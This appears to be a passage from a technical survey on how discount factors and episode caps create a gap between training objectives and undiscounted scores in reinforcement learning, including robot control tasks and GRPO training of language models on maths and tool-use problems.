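Designers can discourage early endings by subtracting a penalty $c$ at each reset. The average reward becomes $(\mathbb{E}[G]-c)/(\mathbb{E}[T]+1)$, and any penalty above 0.625 puts B ahead of A. But too large a penalty rewards the agent for merely prolonging the episode. A policy C that survives for 100 steps and earns nothing has the highest average reward of the three once $c$ exceeds about 2.24. The penalty is therefore an artificial setting with much the same problem as an artificial discount factor.

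If the aim is to match the undiscounted return, setting the penalty to the best possible expected return always works. The numerator is then 0 for the best policy and negative for every policy with a lower return, so the best policy has the highest average reward however long its episodes are. In this example $c = 2$, which gives B an average of 0, A about −0.33 and C about −0.02. However, a designer rarely knows the best return before training.

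Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, report that earlier neural-network methods used a fixed penalty of 100, which can't suit tasks with very different rewards. Their penalty adapts during training and is about ten times the recent average reward per step. They describe the best choice of penalty as an open question.

An adaptive penalty of this size can still leave a large gap. Suppose a careful robot earns 1 per step and stays upright until a cap of 1,000 steps, while a faster one earns 1.05 per step but falls after 500. With a penalty of about 10 for the fall, the faster robot has the higher average reward, about 1.03, but its return is only 525, compared with 1,000 for the careful robot. A fixed penalty of 100 would lower the faster robot's average to 0.85, below the careful robot's. If all rewards were ten times larger, the same fixed penalty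 would be too small, since the faster robot would average 10.3 and the careful one 10.

### Experiments with neural networks

Adamczyk and colleagues modified soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular discounted method that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its behaviour random. Their version, ASAC, removes the discount factor and subtracts a learned average of the reward and bonus at each step. They trained it on six simulated robot tasks (HalfCheetah, Ant, Swimmer, Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid), with 20 runs per task, and scored it by the average return over ten test episodes.

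ASAC learned faster and reached higher returns than three earlier average-reward methods, which made little progress on some of the harder tasks. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of average reward, since all four methods use it and only ASAC has the bonus for randomness. The comparison with SAC is more informative. ASAC outperformed SAC on the tasks where Adamczyk and colleagues compared them, though they present learning curves, not a table of final scores.

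Swimmer gives the clearest evidence about discounting. SAC did poorly there at the usual $\gamma = 0.99$ and could solve the task after careful tuning, but the result was very sensitive to $\gamma$. Swimmer was also the main exception in the experiments by Wan and colleagues, where raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 greatly helped SAC. Swimmer episodes always run to the cap, so average reward and return rank policies almost identically. In Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, a fall can end the episode, so the result also depends on the reset penalty.

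Average-reward learning with neural networks can also be unstable. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, Rojas and Lee (2026) trained a neural-network version of Differential Q-learning on the Atari game Breakout, and its estimate of the average reward sometimes diverged. The convergence proof for tables relies on each update changing a single entry by a known amount. In a network, an update also changes other predictions and may change the intended one by a different amount.

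Rojas and Lee therefore updated the average from the actual change in the network's predictions. This made the estimate more stable and gave higher returns early in training. But they compared only ways of updating the average, so the Breakout experiment doesn't show whether average reward beats discounting. Their earlier *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends average-reward methods to learn the whole distribution of rewards per step. These methods performed about as well as the ones that learn only the average.

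### Steps that take different amounts of time

In some tasks a single action can take a second or an hour, and the natural objective is reward per unit of time. Existing methods estimate this rate by dividing total reward by total time, or a recent average reward by a recent average duration. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is wrong when an action's reward and duration are related, and proposes a harmonic mean of the separate rates, modified to allow zero and negative rewards.

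The harmonic mean gives the correct average speed, 26.7 km/h, for a car that covers the same distance at 20 and then at 40 km/h, but it is generally wrong when the distances or rewards differ. If one action earns 10 in a minute and the next earns 1 in a minute, the agent earns 11 in two minutes, or 5.5 per minute, while the harmonic mean is 1.8. Shtossel and colleagues themselves define the rate as total reward divided by total time, and the renewal-reward theorem shows that dividing average reward by average duration gives the correct long-run rate even when the two are related. Using the harmonic mean therefore changes the learning metric and can itself create a metric gap.

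The experiments use tables rather than neural networks and focus on rewards and durations that change over time. In a task with two states, agents trained in episodes of 1,000 steps and had to find the action with the better long-term rate. The harmonic method succeeded with more combinations of step sizes than two earlier methods, both of which fell to 0% on the harder versions. In those versions, however, the action counted as correct became better only after the 1,000 steps, so a method could be marked as failing for preferring the action that was better in the data it had seen.

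Shtossel and colleagues also simulated Bitcoin trading on 21 stretches of price data, most with 350,000 one-minute decisions. The harmonic method had no advantage when durations were random, but usually did better when larger rewards took longer. The score was the total reward over a fixed number of decisions, not reward per unit of trading time, so a higher score doesn't show that the method estimated the rate more accurately. Neither experiment included a discounted method.

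## Which training methods narrow the gap?

An agent can train directly on the undiscounted return within the step cap, which makes the metric gap zero. But the agent then needs information about the time left, and it has to learn undiscounted values, which often makes neural network training unstable. Most methods therefore match this target only partly, to make learning easier.

### Telling the agent how much time is left

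Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for a step cap. If the task ends at the cap, the agent should receive the remaining time as an input and treat the cap as terminal. If the cap only serves to vary the training data, the agent should bootstrap from the last state. The first approach trains the agent on the capped score when $\gamma = 1$, while the second trains it on the discounted sum of rewards with no cap.

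A task with two states shows why an agent needs to see the clock. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. Once in B, it can't leave and loses 1 at every step. With a cap of 10 steps, the best plan is to jump on the last step, for a return of 1. An agent that cannot see the clock and maximises the infinite discounted sum jumps at once if $\gamma$ is below 0.5, and scores −8. If $\gamma$ is above 0.5, it never jumps and scores 0.

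An agent that has no clock but treats the cap as terminal trains on neither measure. Pardo and colleagues placed one at random on a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in another. Each move gave a reward of -1, and episodes lasted at most three steps. From cells that aren't next to a goal, a third of the agent's moves ended the episode. This acted like geometric termination and lowered the effective discount factor from 0.99 to 0.66. The agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't arrive in time. An agent with a clock stayed put when it couldn't reach a goal in time, and an agent that bootstrapped at the cap always headed for the goal worth 50.

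The resemblance to geometric termination is loose because the apparent chance of ending depends on the agent's behaviour. The apparent chance of ending in the starting state is $1/T$ if the agent stays there throughout an episode of $T$ steps, but zero if it always leaves immediately.

Pardo and colleagues also added the remaining time to the input of the policy-gradient method PPO on 19 simulated control tasks, which significantly improved performance and stability. Without this input, PPO often did as well at first with $\gamma = 0.99$ but then levelled off, and with $\gamma = 1$ its performance often collapsed. With the input and episodes capped at 300 steps, a hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end. The fall came after the cap, so it did not lower the robot's score.

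With bootstrapping at the cap, by contrast, a hopper trained in 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. Pardo and colleagues scored the hopping and walking robots in this experiment by discounted sums over very long episodes, so the results don't show whether bootstrapping would also raise a capped score.

A clock alone doesn't remove the gap. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the agent still maximises the discounted sum up to the cap, so it can undervalue rewards that it has time to collect.

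### The missing weight in policy gradients

The exact gradient of discounted value is

$$\nabla v_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\right].$$

Discounting appears twice in the policy gradient, once inside the action value $q_\gamma$ and once as the weight $\gamma^t$ on the state. Most programs keep the discount in $q_\gamma$ but drop the weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the weight at step 500 is 0.007, so an agent that kept it would learn almost nothing from the second half of a 1,000-step episode. Those steps count fully towards the score, which is a good reason to drop the weight, but the resulting update is no longer the gradient of discounted value.

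Its relation to the undiscounted return follows from the definition of $v_\gamma$. The expected reward at step $t$ is the expected value of $v_\gamma(s_t) - \gamma v_\gamma(s_{t+1})$. Adding this up over an episode that ends in a terminal state of value 0 gives

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \mathbb{E}[v_\gamma(s_0)] + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}[v_\gamma(s_t)] = \sum_s d(s)\,v_\gamma(s),$$

where $d(s) = P(s_0=s) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge1}P(s_t=s)$. A change in the policy affects both factors, so by the product rule

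$$\nabla\mathbb{E}[G] = \sum_s d(s)\,\nabla v_\gamma(s) + \sum_s v_\gamma(s)\,\nabla d(s).$$

*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) proves that the usual update equals the first sum. The update therefore leaves out the policy's effect on which states the agent visits, as the average-reward version did earlier. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) gives an upper bound, proportional to $1-\gamma$, on the missing part.

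Nota and Thomas also show that the update need not be the gradient of any function. In their example, the agent moves from the first state to the second with probability $p$, and otherwise the episode ends. In the second state it earns 1 with probability $q$ and otherwise nothing. Separate parameters control $p$ and $q$. If the update were the gradient of some function, that function would rise by $\gamma q$ per unit of $p$ and by $p$ per unit of $q$. Raising $p$ from 0 to 1 and then $q$ from 0 to 1 would give a total rise of $0 + 1 = 1$. Raising $q$ first would give $0 + \gamma = \gamma$. Both orders start and end at the same points, so the two totals would have to be equal, and no such function exists when $\gamma$ is below 1.

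This is harmless in that example, where both parameters still move towards the best policy. In another example, the update leads to the worst policy. The agent has a single parameter, so it chooses action 1 with the same probability in every state. Always choosing action 1 brings rewards of 1, −2 and 100, and always choosing action 2 brings −1, 2 and −100. At $\gamma = 0$, the update from the first state favours action 1, but the update from the second favours action 2 twice as strongly, and neither accounts for the third reward. The agent gets a return of −99 instead of 99, and a discounted value of −1 instead of 1. Nota and Thomas say that longer tasks can produce similar failures at $\gamma = 0.99$.

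They reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library and found that all of them omit the weight, but only one of the accompanying papers mentions this. The proof doesn't apply directly to all eight, since some also reuse old data or add bonuses for random behaviour.

### Why the biased update works in practice

*A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) tested the biased update on six simulated robots, with episodes capped at 1,000 steps. PPO received the time as an input and weighted every state equally. The researchers varied only the discount factor of the critic, the network that estimates values, from 0.95 to 1. On every robot, a discount factor below 1 gave the highest undiscounted return, even though only $\gamma = 1$ matches that score.

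Less random variation in the targets explains part of this, but Zhang and colleagues found another cause. They replaced the discounted critic with one that estimates the undiscounted sum of the next $H$ rewards. The best $H$ was usually well below 1,024 when the network learned only the sums for horizons up to $H$. But $H = 1{,}024$ was almost always among the best choices when the network learned the sums for all horizons up to 1,024, whatever the value of $H$. They conclude that different horizons need different internal features, and that good features may be harder to learn for long horizons.

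Zhang and colleagues then scored agents by discounted value, for which the weight $\gamma^t$ belongs in the update. Ordinary PPO, which omits the weight, still did better than PPO with the weight restored in 8 of 12 combinations of robot and discount factor. A third version also restored the weight. It used the extra updates from later states only to train the layers that its policy shared with a second, unused policy. In all eight of those combinations it improved on the version that only restored the weight, and in five it roughly matched ordinary PPO.

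Finally, they reversed the sign of all rewards after the point where $\gamma^t$ falls below 0.05, which is step 299 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Ordinary PPO then lost by a large margin in 10 of the 12 combinations because it kept learning from steps that had little weight in the discounted objective. Those steps would count under a capped score, so this result does not support restoring the $\gamma^t$ weight when the score is undiscounted.

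### Building a long horizon from a short one

On many simulated robots, researchers train with $\gamma = 0.99$, an effective horizon of 100 steps, and score over 1,000. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.999 would match the two, but Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, found that this generally made PPO worse. They instead approximate the value at a high discount factor $\gamma'$ from values at a lower one:

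$$v_{\gamma'}(s) \approx v_\gamma(s) + \frac{\gamma'-\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[v_\gamma(s_\tau)].$$

Here $\tau$ is a number of steps, at least 1, drawn from the geometric distribution with stopping probability $1-\gamma$. (Tang and colleagues give its probabilities as $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, which add up to $\gamma$ rather than 1; the exponent should be $t-1$.) Each further term adds another independently drawn number of steps and another factor of $(\gamma'-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$.

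With a reward of 1 per step, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\gamma' = 0.999$, that factor is 0.9. The starting value is 100 and the target is 1,000. One correction gives 190, ten give 686 and fifty give 995. With exact values the error keeps shrinking, but each term the agent estimates from samples adds noise. In a random task with ten states, the error first fell as Tang and colleagues added terms, then rose slightly.

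For the robots, they used one correction and gave the corrected estimate a weight of only 1%. The agent generally beat PPO at discount factors of both 0.99 and 0.999 over five runs per task. Unless the program scales the two estimates differently, the longer horizon probably didn't cause this gain, because by the formula the mixture only raises the weight of a reward 500 steps ahead from 0.0066 to 0.0069.

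Tang and colleagues also applied the expansion to the missing weight. With a hundred terms, the update at step $t$ gets a weight close to $0.999^t$, which falls from 1 to 0.37 over the episode. This weighting improved on ordinary PPO more consistently than adding a clock did, although the clock sometimes gave the higher score. In both versions the action values still use $\gamma = 0.99$, so consequences hundreds of steps away count for little.

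### Changing the rewards

*Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) keeps the low discount factor and changes the rewards so that the discounted optimum is also the undiscounted one. Such rewards always exist for episodes of limited length if $\gamma$ is above 0, because dividing the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ cancels the discounting. But rewards rescaled this way depend on time and can become very large. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward at step 100 has to be about 38,000 times its original size.

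Tessler and Mannor therefore train a network on pairs of recorded stretches of experience to produce new rewards whose discounted sum is higher for the stretch with the higher true total. Their proof requires rewards that depend on time, but their algorithm as written uses only the state, so the proof applies only if the state includes a clock.

In a small grid, each step gives a reward of −1, except in a puddle on the way to the goal, where it gives −0.5. The best return is −6.5. With $\gamma$ below about 0.7, an agent trained on the original rewards stays in the puddle and scores −11. On the hopping robot, the original rewards gave the best results at $\gamma = 0.99$. Changed rewards improved the score at that setting and at lower ones, but did not reduce the instability at higher ones.

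Yin and colleagues argue that raising $\gamma$ can't solve the problem in tasks where the agent can go round in circles. Their example, described at the beginning, supports this only because the reward for returning from B to A equals $\gamma$. Call that reward $c$. Starting from A, circling has a discounted value of $(-1+c\gamma)/(1-\gamma^2)$ and leaving has $-1-\gamma$. Circling is therefore better exactly when

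$$\gamma + \gamma^2 < 1 + c.$$

With $c = \gamma$, circling is optimal at every discount factor below 1, but with $c$ fixed at 0.9, it stops being optimal once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.966. Any other fixed $c$ below 1 also has a threshold, as expected from Blackwell's theorem. If $c$ is 1 or more, circling loses nothing in the long run.

Their upper bound on the loss doesn't answer the question either, because it is infinite whenever an agent can circle forever, even at $c = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, where the gap is zero.

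Their remedies can still help when $\gamma$ has to stay low. One is to give the terminal state a nonzero value during training. With $c = \gamma = 0.9$, a terminal value of $2/\gamma$, or about 2.22, raises the value of leaving from −1.9 to −0.1. The value of circling remains −1, so the agent leaves.

Yin and colleagues derive safe ranges for the terminal value, but the guarantees are weak. If all rewards are positive, a sufficiently negative terminal value makes the agent avoid ending the episode. Every policy that never ends the episode has an infinite total reward, so all such policies are optimal under the theorem, even if one earns twice as much per step as another and would score twice as much under a step cap. If all rewards are negative, the theorem guarantees only that the agent won't adopt the worst policy.

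A wrong terminal value can also create a gap where none existed. CartPole gives a reward of 1 per step, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ the usual terminal value of 0 leads to the right policy. When Yin and colleagues set it to 100.1, slightly more than the discounted return from balancing forever, one of their two agents learned to drop the pole within ten steps.

Their other remedy changes the rewards in recorded episodes. It sorts the episodes by total return, sorts their discounted sums separately, then matches the two lists in order, so the episode with the highest total gets the highest discounted sum. It also enforces a minimum slope, so that among the better episodes a higher total always brings a clearly higher discounted sum. Finally, it spreads the required change evenly over the rewards in each episode.

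This ranks episodes correctly but may rank policies incorrectly. Suppose one policy always scores 5, and another scores 0 or 9 with equal chance, for an average of 4.5. If the program assigns discounted sums of 0, 2 and 6 to scores of 0, 5 and 9, the second policy's discounted sum averages 3, while the first policy's is 2. The agent would then choose the riskier policy, although its average score is lower.

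Yin and colleagues tested the method with DQN, SAC and TD3 on a simulated moon lander and two robots, switching to it halfway through training. At $\gamma = 0.97$ it significantly improved the return in every case, and on the lander it brought results close to those at 0.99. In tasks with a cap of 8,000 steps it beat ordinary training at both 0.99 and 0.999. The minimum slope needs tuning, since SAC's average return on the lander with continuous controls fell from 218 to 119 when the slope rose from 0.1 to 0.4.

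### What theory guarantees

Guo, Hu and Zhang (2021), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Fictitious Discount Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, prove convergence results for agents that discount although their score doesn't. Their score is the average reward over $H$ steps, which ranks policies like the capped return when every episode has the same length. They use average reward as a bridge between the two measures. For any policy that ignores the clock, the long-run average reward $g$ satisfies

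$$\left|\frac{\mathbb{E}[G]}{H} - g\right| \le \frac{2r_{\max}C}{H(1-\alpha)}, \qquad \left|(1-\gamma)v_\gamma - g\right| \le \frac{2(1-\gamma)\,r_{\max}C}{1-\alpha}.$$

The constants $C$ and $\alpha$ describe how fast the agent's distribution over states settles. After $h$ steps, its distance from the long-run distribution is at most $C\alpha^h$. For the machine that breaks down and returns to work, $\alpha = 0.6$, $r_{\max} = 4$ and $C$ is about 1. With a cap of 100 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, both upper limits are 0.2, while the actual differences, starting from a working machine, are about 0.025.

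Both limits apply to the reward per step. With a fixed $\gamma$, the second does not depend on episode length, so the loss over an episode can grow in proportion to $H$. A loss of 0.01 per step adds up to 10 points over 1,000 steps. The results also require that the agent can get from any state to any other under every policy, which rules out tasks where a robot can fall and end the episode.

Guo and colleagues analyse the usual policy-gradient update and a version that restores the weight $\gamma^t$. Restoring the weight reduces the bias and improves the guarantee, but it usually hurt performance in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. These findings are compatible because the guarantees apply to policies with a separate parameter for every state and action, while the benefit of dropping the weight seems to come from the features that a neural network learns.

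### A discount factor for each state

*AdaGamma* trains a small network to set a discount factor between 0.9 and 0.999 in each state. Minimising the bootstrapping error is a poor way to train this network, because the discount factor is part of the target. In one test, it gave nearly the same discount factor everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.0014 across states. The method instead compares the one-step target, $r + \gamma(s)V(s')$, with a multi-step target, which adds the rewards over several steps to a later value estimate and discounts both at a separate reference rate. This raised the standard deviation to 0.022.

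The reference rate is itself below 1, so this procedure does not target the undiscounted return. If the value estimates were exactly right for the reference rate, the best choice would be that same rate in every state. The network therefore mainly learns to correct errors in the estimates. This correction appears useful, since SAC's score on a simulated humanoid rose from about 5,371 to 6,908. The accompanying theory covers only the tabular case with discount factors that have stopped changing, and it includes no comparison with the undiscounted optimum.

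### Which methods target the capped score

| Method | What the agent maximises | Relation to the capped score |
|---|---|---|
| Clock as input, cap as terminal, $\gamma = 1$ | Return within the cap | Identical |
| The same with $\gamma < 1$ | Discounted sum up to the cap | Approaches it as $\gamma$ nears 1 |
| Bootstrapping at the cap | Endless discounted sum | Ignores the cap |
| Policy gradient without the weight $\gamma^t$ | In general, no single quantity | Follows part of its gradient |
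| Taylor expansion of the values | Approximate value at a higher $\gamma$ | Closer than at the lower $\gamma$ |
| Rewards divided by $\gamma^t$ up to the cap, with a clock | Return within the cap | Identical, but learned rewards only approximate it |
| Changed terminal value | Discounted sum plus a final bonus or penalty | Same best policy in some tasks |
| Recalibrated episodes | Reassigned discounted sums | Same order of episodes, not always of policies |
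| Discount factor for each state | Discounted sum with varying rates | No direct link |

Evolutionary methods also target the capped score, but Tessler and Mannor point out that they generally need far more data. Logarithmic Q-learning isn't in the table because it changes how the agent stores values, not what it maximises.

Training on the exact target doesn't guarantee the highest score. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the agents had a clock, and with $\gamma = 1$ they trained on the capped return itself, yet they always scored better when the critic used a lower discount factor. The exact target may also be the wrong one if the cap is only a convenience of the experiment. The hopper that throws itself forward at step 300 scores better than one that keeps its balance, but it is useless if the goal is a robot that keeps going.

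## What does discounting do in training language models to reason?

Neural-network agents that control simulated robots often need a discount factor below 1 to learn well, even though their scores are undiscounted. Researchers who train language models to solve mathematics problems can usually train them without discounting, but some have begun to discount anyway because it makes the answers shorter.

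### Tokens as steps

A language model writes its response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to treat this as a Markov decision process. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The episode ends when the model writes an end token or reaches a length limit. For mathematics problems, a program then checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct, and all other rewards are 0.

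The length limit is the step cap, so the expected return is the probability of a correct answer within the limit. Ayoub and colleagues point out that this is the usual definition of accuracy with one response per question. Training at $\gamma = 1$ therefore has a metric gap of zero. The text so far also shows the model how many steps have passed, which Pardo and colleagues had to add to their agents' input.

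Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models set $\gamma$ to 1 and that researchers rarely try other values. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, a collection of training tasks for language-model agents, also observe that successful token-level training tends to combine $\gamma = 1$ with a single reward at the end, though neither paper gives a count.

Training without a discount is easier here partly because a leading method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), doesn't bootstrap. The model writes a group of responses to each question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and assigns this score to every token in the response (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025, *Group Policy Gradient*). GRPO has no value estimates that could become unstable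 at $\gamma = 1$, and the return never exceeds 1 however long the response is.

### What a lower discount factor adds

If the model finishes its response at step $\tau$, the discounted value is

$$v_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\tau-1}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\}\right].$$

The expected discounted reward is, by the identity for geometric termination, the accuracy the model would have if its responses were cut off with probability $1-\gamma$ after every token and unfinished responses counted as wrong. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a 200-token response would be completed with probability 0.82 and a 500-token response with probability 0.61.

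Discounting can change which policy training favours, because response length depends on the policy. If all responses had the same length, discounting would only rescale accuracy, as in the fixed-length tasks described earlier. Suppose a concise policy always writes 200 tokens and is right 80% of the time, while a careful one always writes 500 and is right 95% of the time. At $\gamma = 0.999$ their discounted values are 0.66 and 0.58, so training favours the concise policy and the metric gap is 15 percentage points of accuracy. The careful policy has the higher discounted value only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.9994.

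*SHAPE* (2026) describes a method that lowers the discount factor as a segment of reasoning gets longer, and proves that correct solutions still earn more than incorrect ones at any length. Ordinary discounting of a single final reward also has this property, since $\gamma^{\tau-1}$ is always positive. The property doesn't protect accuracy, because the concise policy can still earn a higher average discounted reward than the careful one.

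*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* bounds the distortion from discounting. If episodes last at most $H$ steps and succeed with probability $p$, the discounted value lies between $\gamma^H p$ and $p$, so choosing $\gamma \ge (1-\xi)^{1/H}$ keeps it within $\xi$ of $p$. The metric gap is then also at most $\xi$, because the policy with the highest discounted value has an accuracy at least equal to that value, and that value is at most $\xi$ below the best possible accuracy.

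With a limit of 4,096 tokens and $\xi = 0.01$, this requires $\gamma$ to be at least 0.9999975, an effective horizon of about 400,000 tokens. The bound is conservative because it covers correct responses that use all 4,096 tokens. In the example with 200 and 500 tokens, $\gamma = 0.9995$ is enough to close the gap.

Most researchers who want shorter responses leave $\gamma$ at 1 and change the reward. Yang and colleagues describe two such methods. One gives no reward to responses longer than a cut-off, which is tightened during training. The other applies a penalty that grows with the excess length. A hard cut-off gives the full reward to every correct response within the limit, while discounting lowers the reward slightly with every token.

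### Accuracy first, length second

Ayoub and colleagues examine what happens as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Let $L$ be the mean length of the correct responses and $H$ the length limit. They show that

$$v_\gamma = p\left[1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\right] + R, \qquad |R| \le \tfrac{1}{2}(H-1)(H-2)(1-\gamma)^2.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9999$, making every correct response 100 tokens longer lowers the discounted return about as much as losing 1% of the correct answers. For the careful policy above, the formula without $R$ gives 0.903, close to the exact 0.904. At $\gamma = 0.999$ it gives 0.48 instead of 0.58, so the approximation works only for very high discount factors.

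A policy that is optimal for every $\gamma$ close enough to 1 has the highest undiscounted return, which here is accuracy. Because of the length term, it must also have the shortest correct responses of all the policies with that accuracy. This is the main theorem of Ayoub and colleagues. It implies that some shortening is possible without lowering accuracy whenever the most accurate policies differ in the length of their correct responses.

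The Blackwell discount factor determines how close $\gamma$ must be to 1. Ayoub and colleagues prove an upper bound on this factor, but the bound depends on the number of states. For a language model, every possible text is a state, so the bound is far too close to 1 to help in choosing $\gamma$.

The theorem also covers only the length of correct responses. Suppose two policies are each right 60% of the time and use 200 tokens for a correct response. When they are wrong, one uses 300 tokens and the other 4,000. Their discounted values are equal at every $\gamma$, because a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 at any length. Ayoub and colleagues describe a small penalty per token as equivalent to discounting, but such a penalty would favour the policy with shorter wrong answers. It could also teach a model to stop early on questions it usually gets wrong.

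The theorem leaves out GRPO's normalization, which subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a group has four correct responses of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens. At $\gamma = 1$ their rewards are equal, so the group produces no update. At $\gamma = 0.9999$ the rewards range from 0.99 down to 0.96, and normalization turns them into scores from about 1.3 to −1.3. At $\gamma = 0.99999$ the rewards differ by only 0.003, but the scores are almost the same. Raising $\gamma$ towards 1 therefore hardly weakens the pressure to be brief on questions that the model always answers correctly.

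### Experiments on mathematics problems

Ayoub and colleagues trained four language models with GRPO, with and without discounting. For the discounted runs, they multiplied the reward for a correct answer by $\gamma^K$, where $K$ is the number of tokens in the reasoning part of the response, and left the final answer and a separate reward for correct formatting undiscounted. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 point. The model sometimes left out formatting tags that the checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

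They also penalised the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself. Without this penalty, they warn, a discounted model can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. Shorter responses provide less training text, so the researchers sometimes sampled more responses per question from the discounted models to equalise the number of tokens. The extra responses may themselves have improved accuracy.

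| Model | Problems | Accuracy (%), $\gamma = 1$ | Accuracy (%), $\gamma < 1$ | Tokens, $\gamma = 1$ | Tokens, $\gamma < 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06 | 91.07 | 217.6 | 170.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87 | 81.07 | 125.4 | 108.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491.3 | 385.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48 | 24.75 | 328.4 | 257.7 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.00 | 61.00 | 1,134.3 | 716.3 |
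| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00 | 19.33 | 1,263.9 | 800.1 |
| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.46 | 29.85 | 553.7 | 318.1 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.91 | 35.67 | 1,059.9 | 707.6 |

The GSM8K and MATH figures are averages over three training runs with ten evaluations each, and the others are averages over five evaluations per model. On the same four sets used for Phi-4, the fourth model, Qwen2.5 14B, wrote responses that were 14% to 22% shorter. Its accuracy rose by 9.5 points on AMC 2023 and changed by less than a point on the other three.

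The large gains on AMC and AIME are weak evidence that brevity improves reasoning, because these test sets are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so Phi-4's gain there is fewer than two extra correct answers per evaluation. The stable accuracy on GSM8K and MATH is more convincing.

That stability partly reflects how Ayoub and colleagues chose $\gamma$. They tried several values, kept those whose training accuracy matched or exceeded that of the undiscounted run, and reported the one with the shortest responses. The results therefore show that each model had a suitable discount factor and that the match in training accuracy largely carried over to new problems, but not that an arbitrary value near 1 would preserve accuracy.

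A separate experiment with Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K varied $\gamma$ directly. Lower values reliably shortened responses, but accuracy fell when discounting was too strong, as in the example of the concise and careful policies.

### Agents that act over many turns

Language models also work as agents that call tools and use the results to choose their next action. Researchers who discount in this setting usually do so per turn, not per token, so their results don't directly replicate those of Ayoub and colleagues.

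Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B to guess a number from 1 to 50, with feedback on whether the hidden number was larger or smaller. Lower discount factors led to fewer turns and brought the agent close to binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess. Liu and colleagues give the optimum as $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6 turns, but binary search needs 4.9 guesses on average and never more than 6. Using fewer turns doesn't conflict with success in this game, so discounting puts little accuracy at risk.

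They also argue that GRPO rules out this incentive because it treats a whole interaction as one action, which fixes $\gamma$ at 1. But a designer can multiply the final reward by a power of $\gamma$ before GRPO compares the responses, as Ayoub and colleagues did.

Some results on tool use also favour mild discounting. *PORTool* (2025) compares four values of $\gamma$, and 0.95 gave the highest final reward for correct outcomes and the fewest tool calls. At $\gamma = 1$ the agent made more calls, and at $\gamma = 0$ it improved slowly because its early steps got no credit for the outcome. In *Learning to Explore* (2026), where $\gamma$ controls how much reward an agent gets for gathering information, the number of steps rose steadily as $\gamma$ increased from 0.5 to 1. Low values gave too little encouragement to explore, while values near 1 led agents to collect redundant information.

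Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the clearest contrary result in *ProCredit*. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks across several simulated apps, such as changing one alarm and disabling the others. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the final state passes every check, and a smaller reward for each turn that increases the share of checks passed. The table gives the percentage of the 168 test tasks that the agent completed, averaged over three training runs.

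| Model size (parameters) | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 0.95$ | $\gamma = 0.95$ only when every attempt in a group succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 71.5 | 68.5 | 71.7 |
| 9 billion | 78.2 | 68.2 | 73.6 |
| 35 billion | 78.7 | 65.1 | 74.3 |

The difference is about as large as the variation between runs for the smallest model, but much larger for the other two. A second algorithm, GiGPO, also did worse with discounting at the two larger sizes, by 5.5 and 17.4 points.

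Ma and colleagues call the cause a length tax. At $\gamma = 0.95$, each additional turn takes 5% off the credit that earlier turns receive for later rewards, whether or not the turn was useful. In training groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt got the highest average credit over 90% of the time. When the researchers recalculated credit for the same attempts at $\gamma = 1$, the shortest attempt came first in 5% to 16% of groups.

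The discounted agents learned to take fewer turns and failed more often on tasks that needed many. On hard tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model's average fell from 31 turns to 24, and its success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%. Its success rate on easy tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 88.6%, although Ma and colleagues say that easy tasks were almost unaffected. Their description is true of the smallest model.

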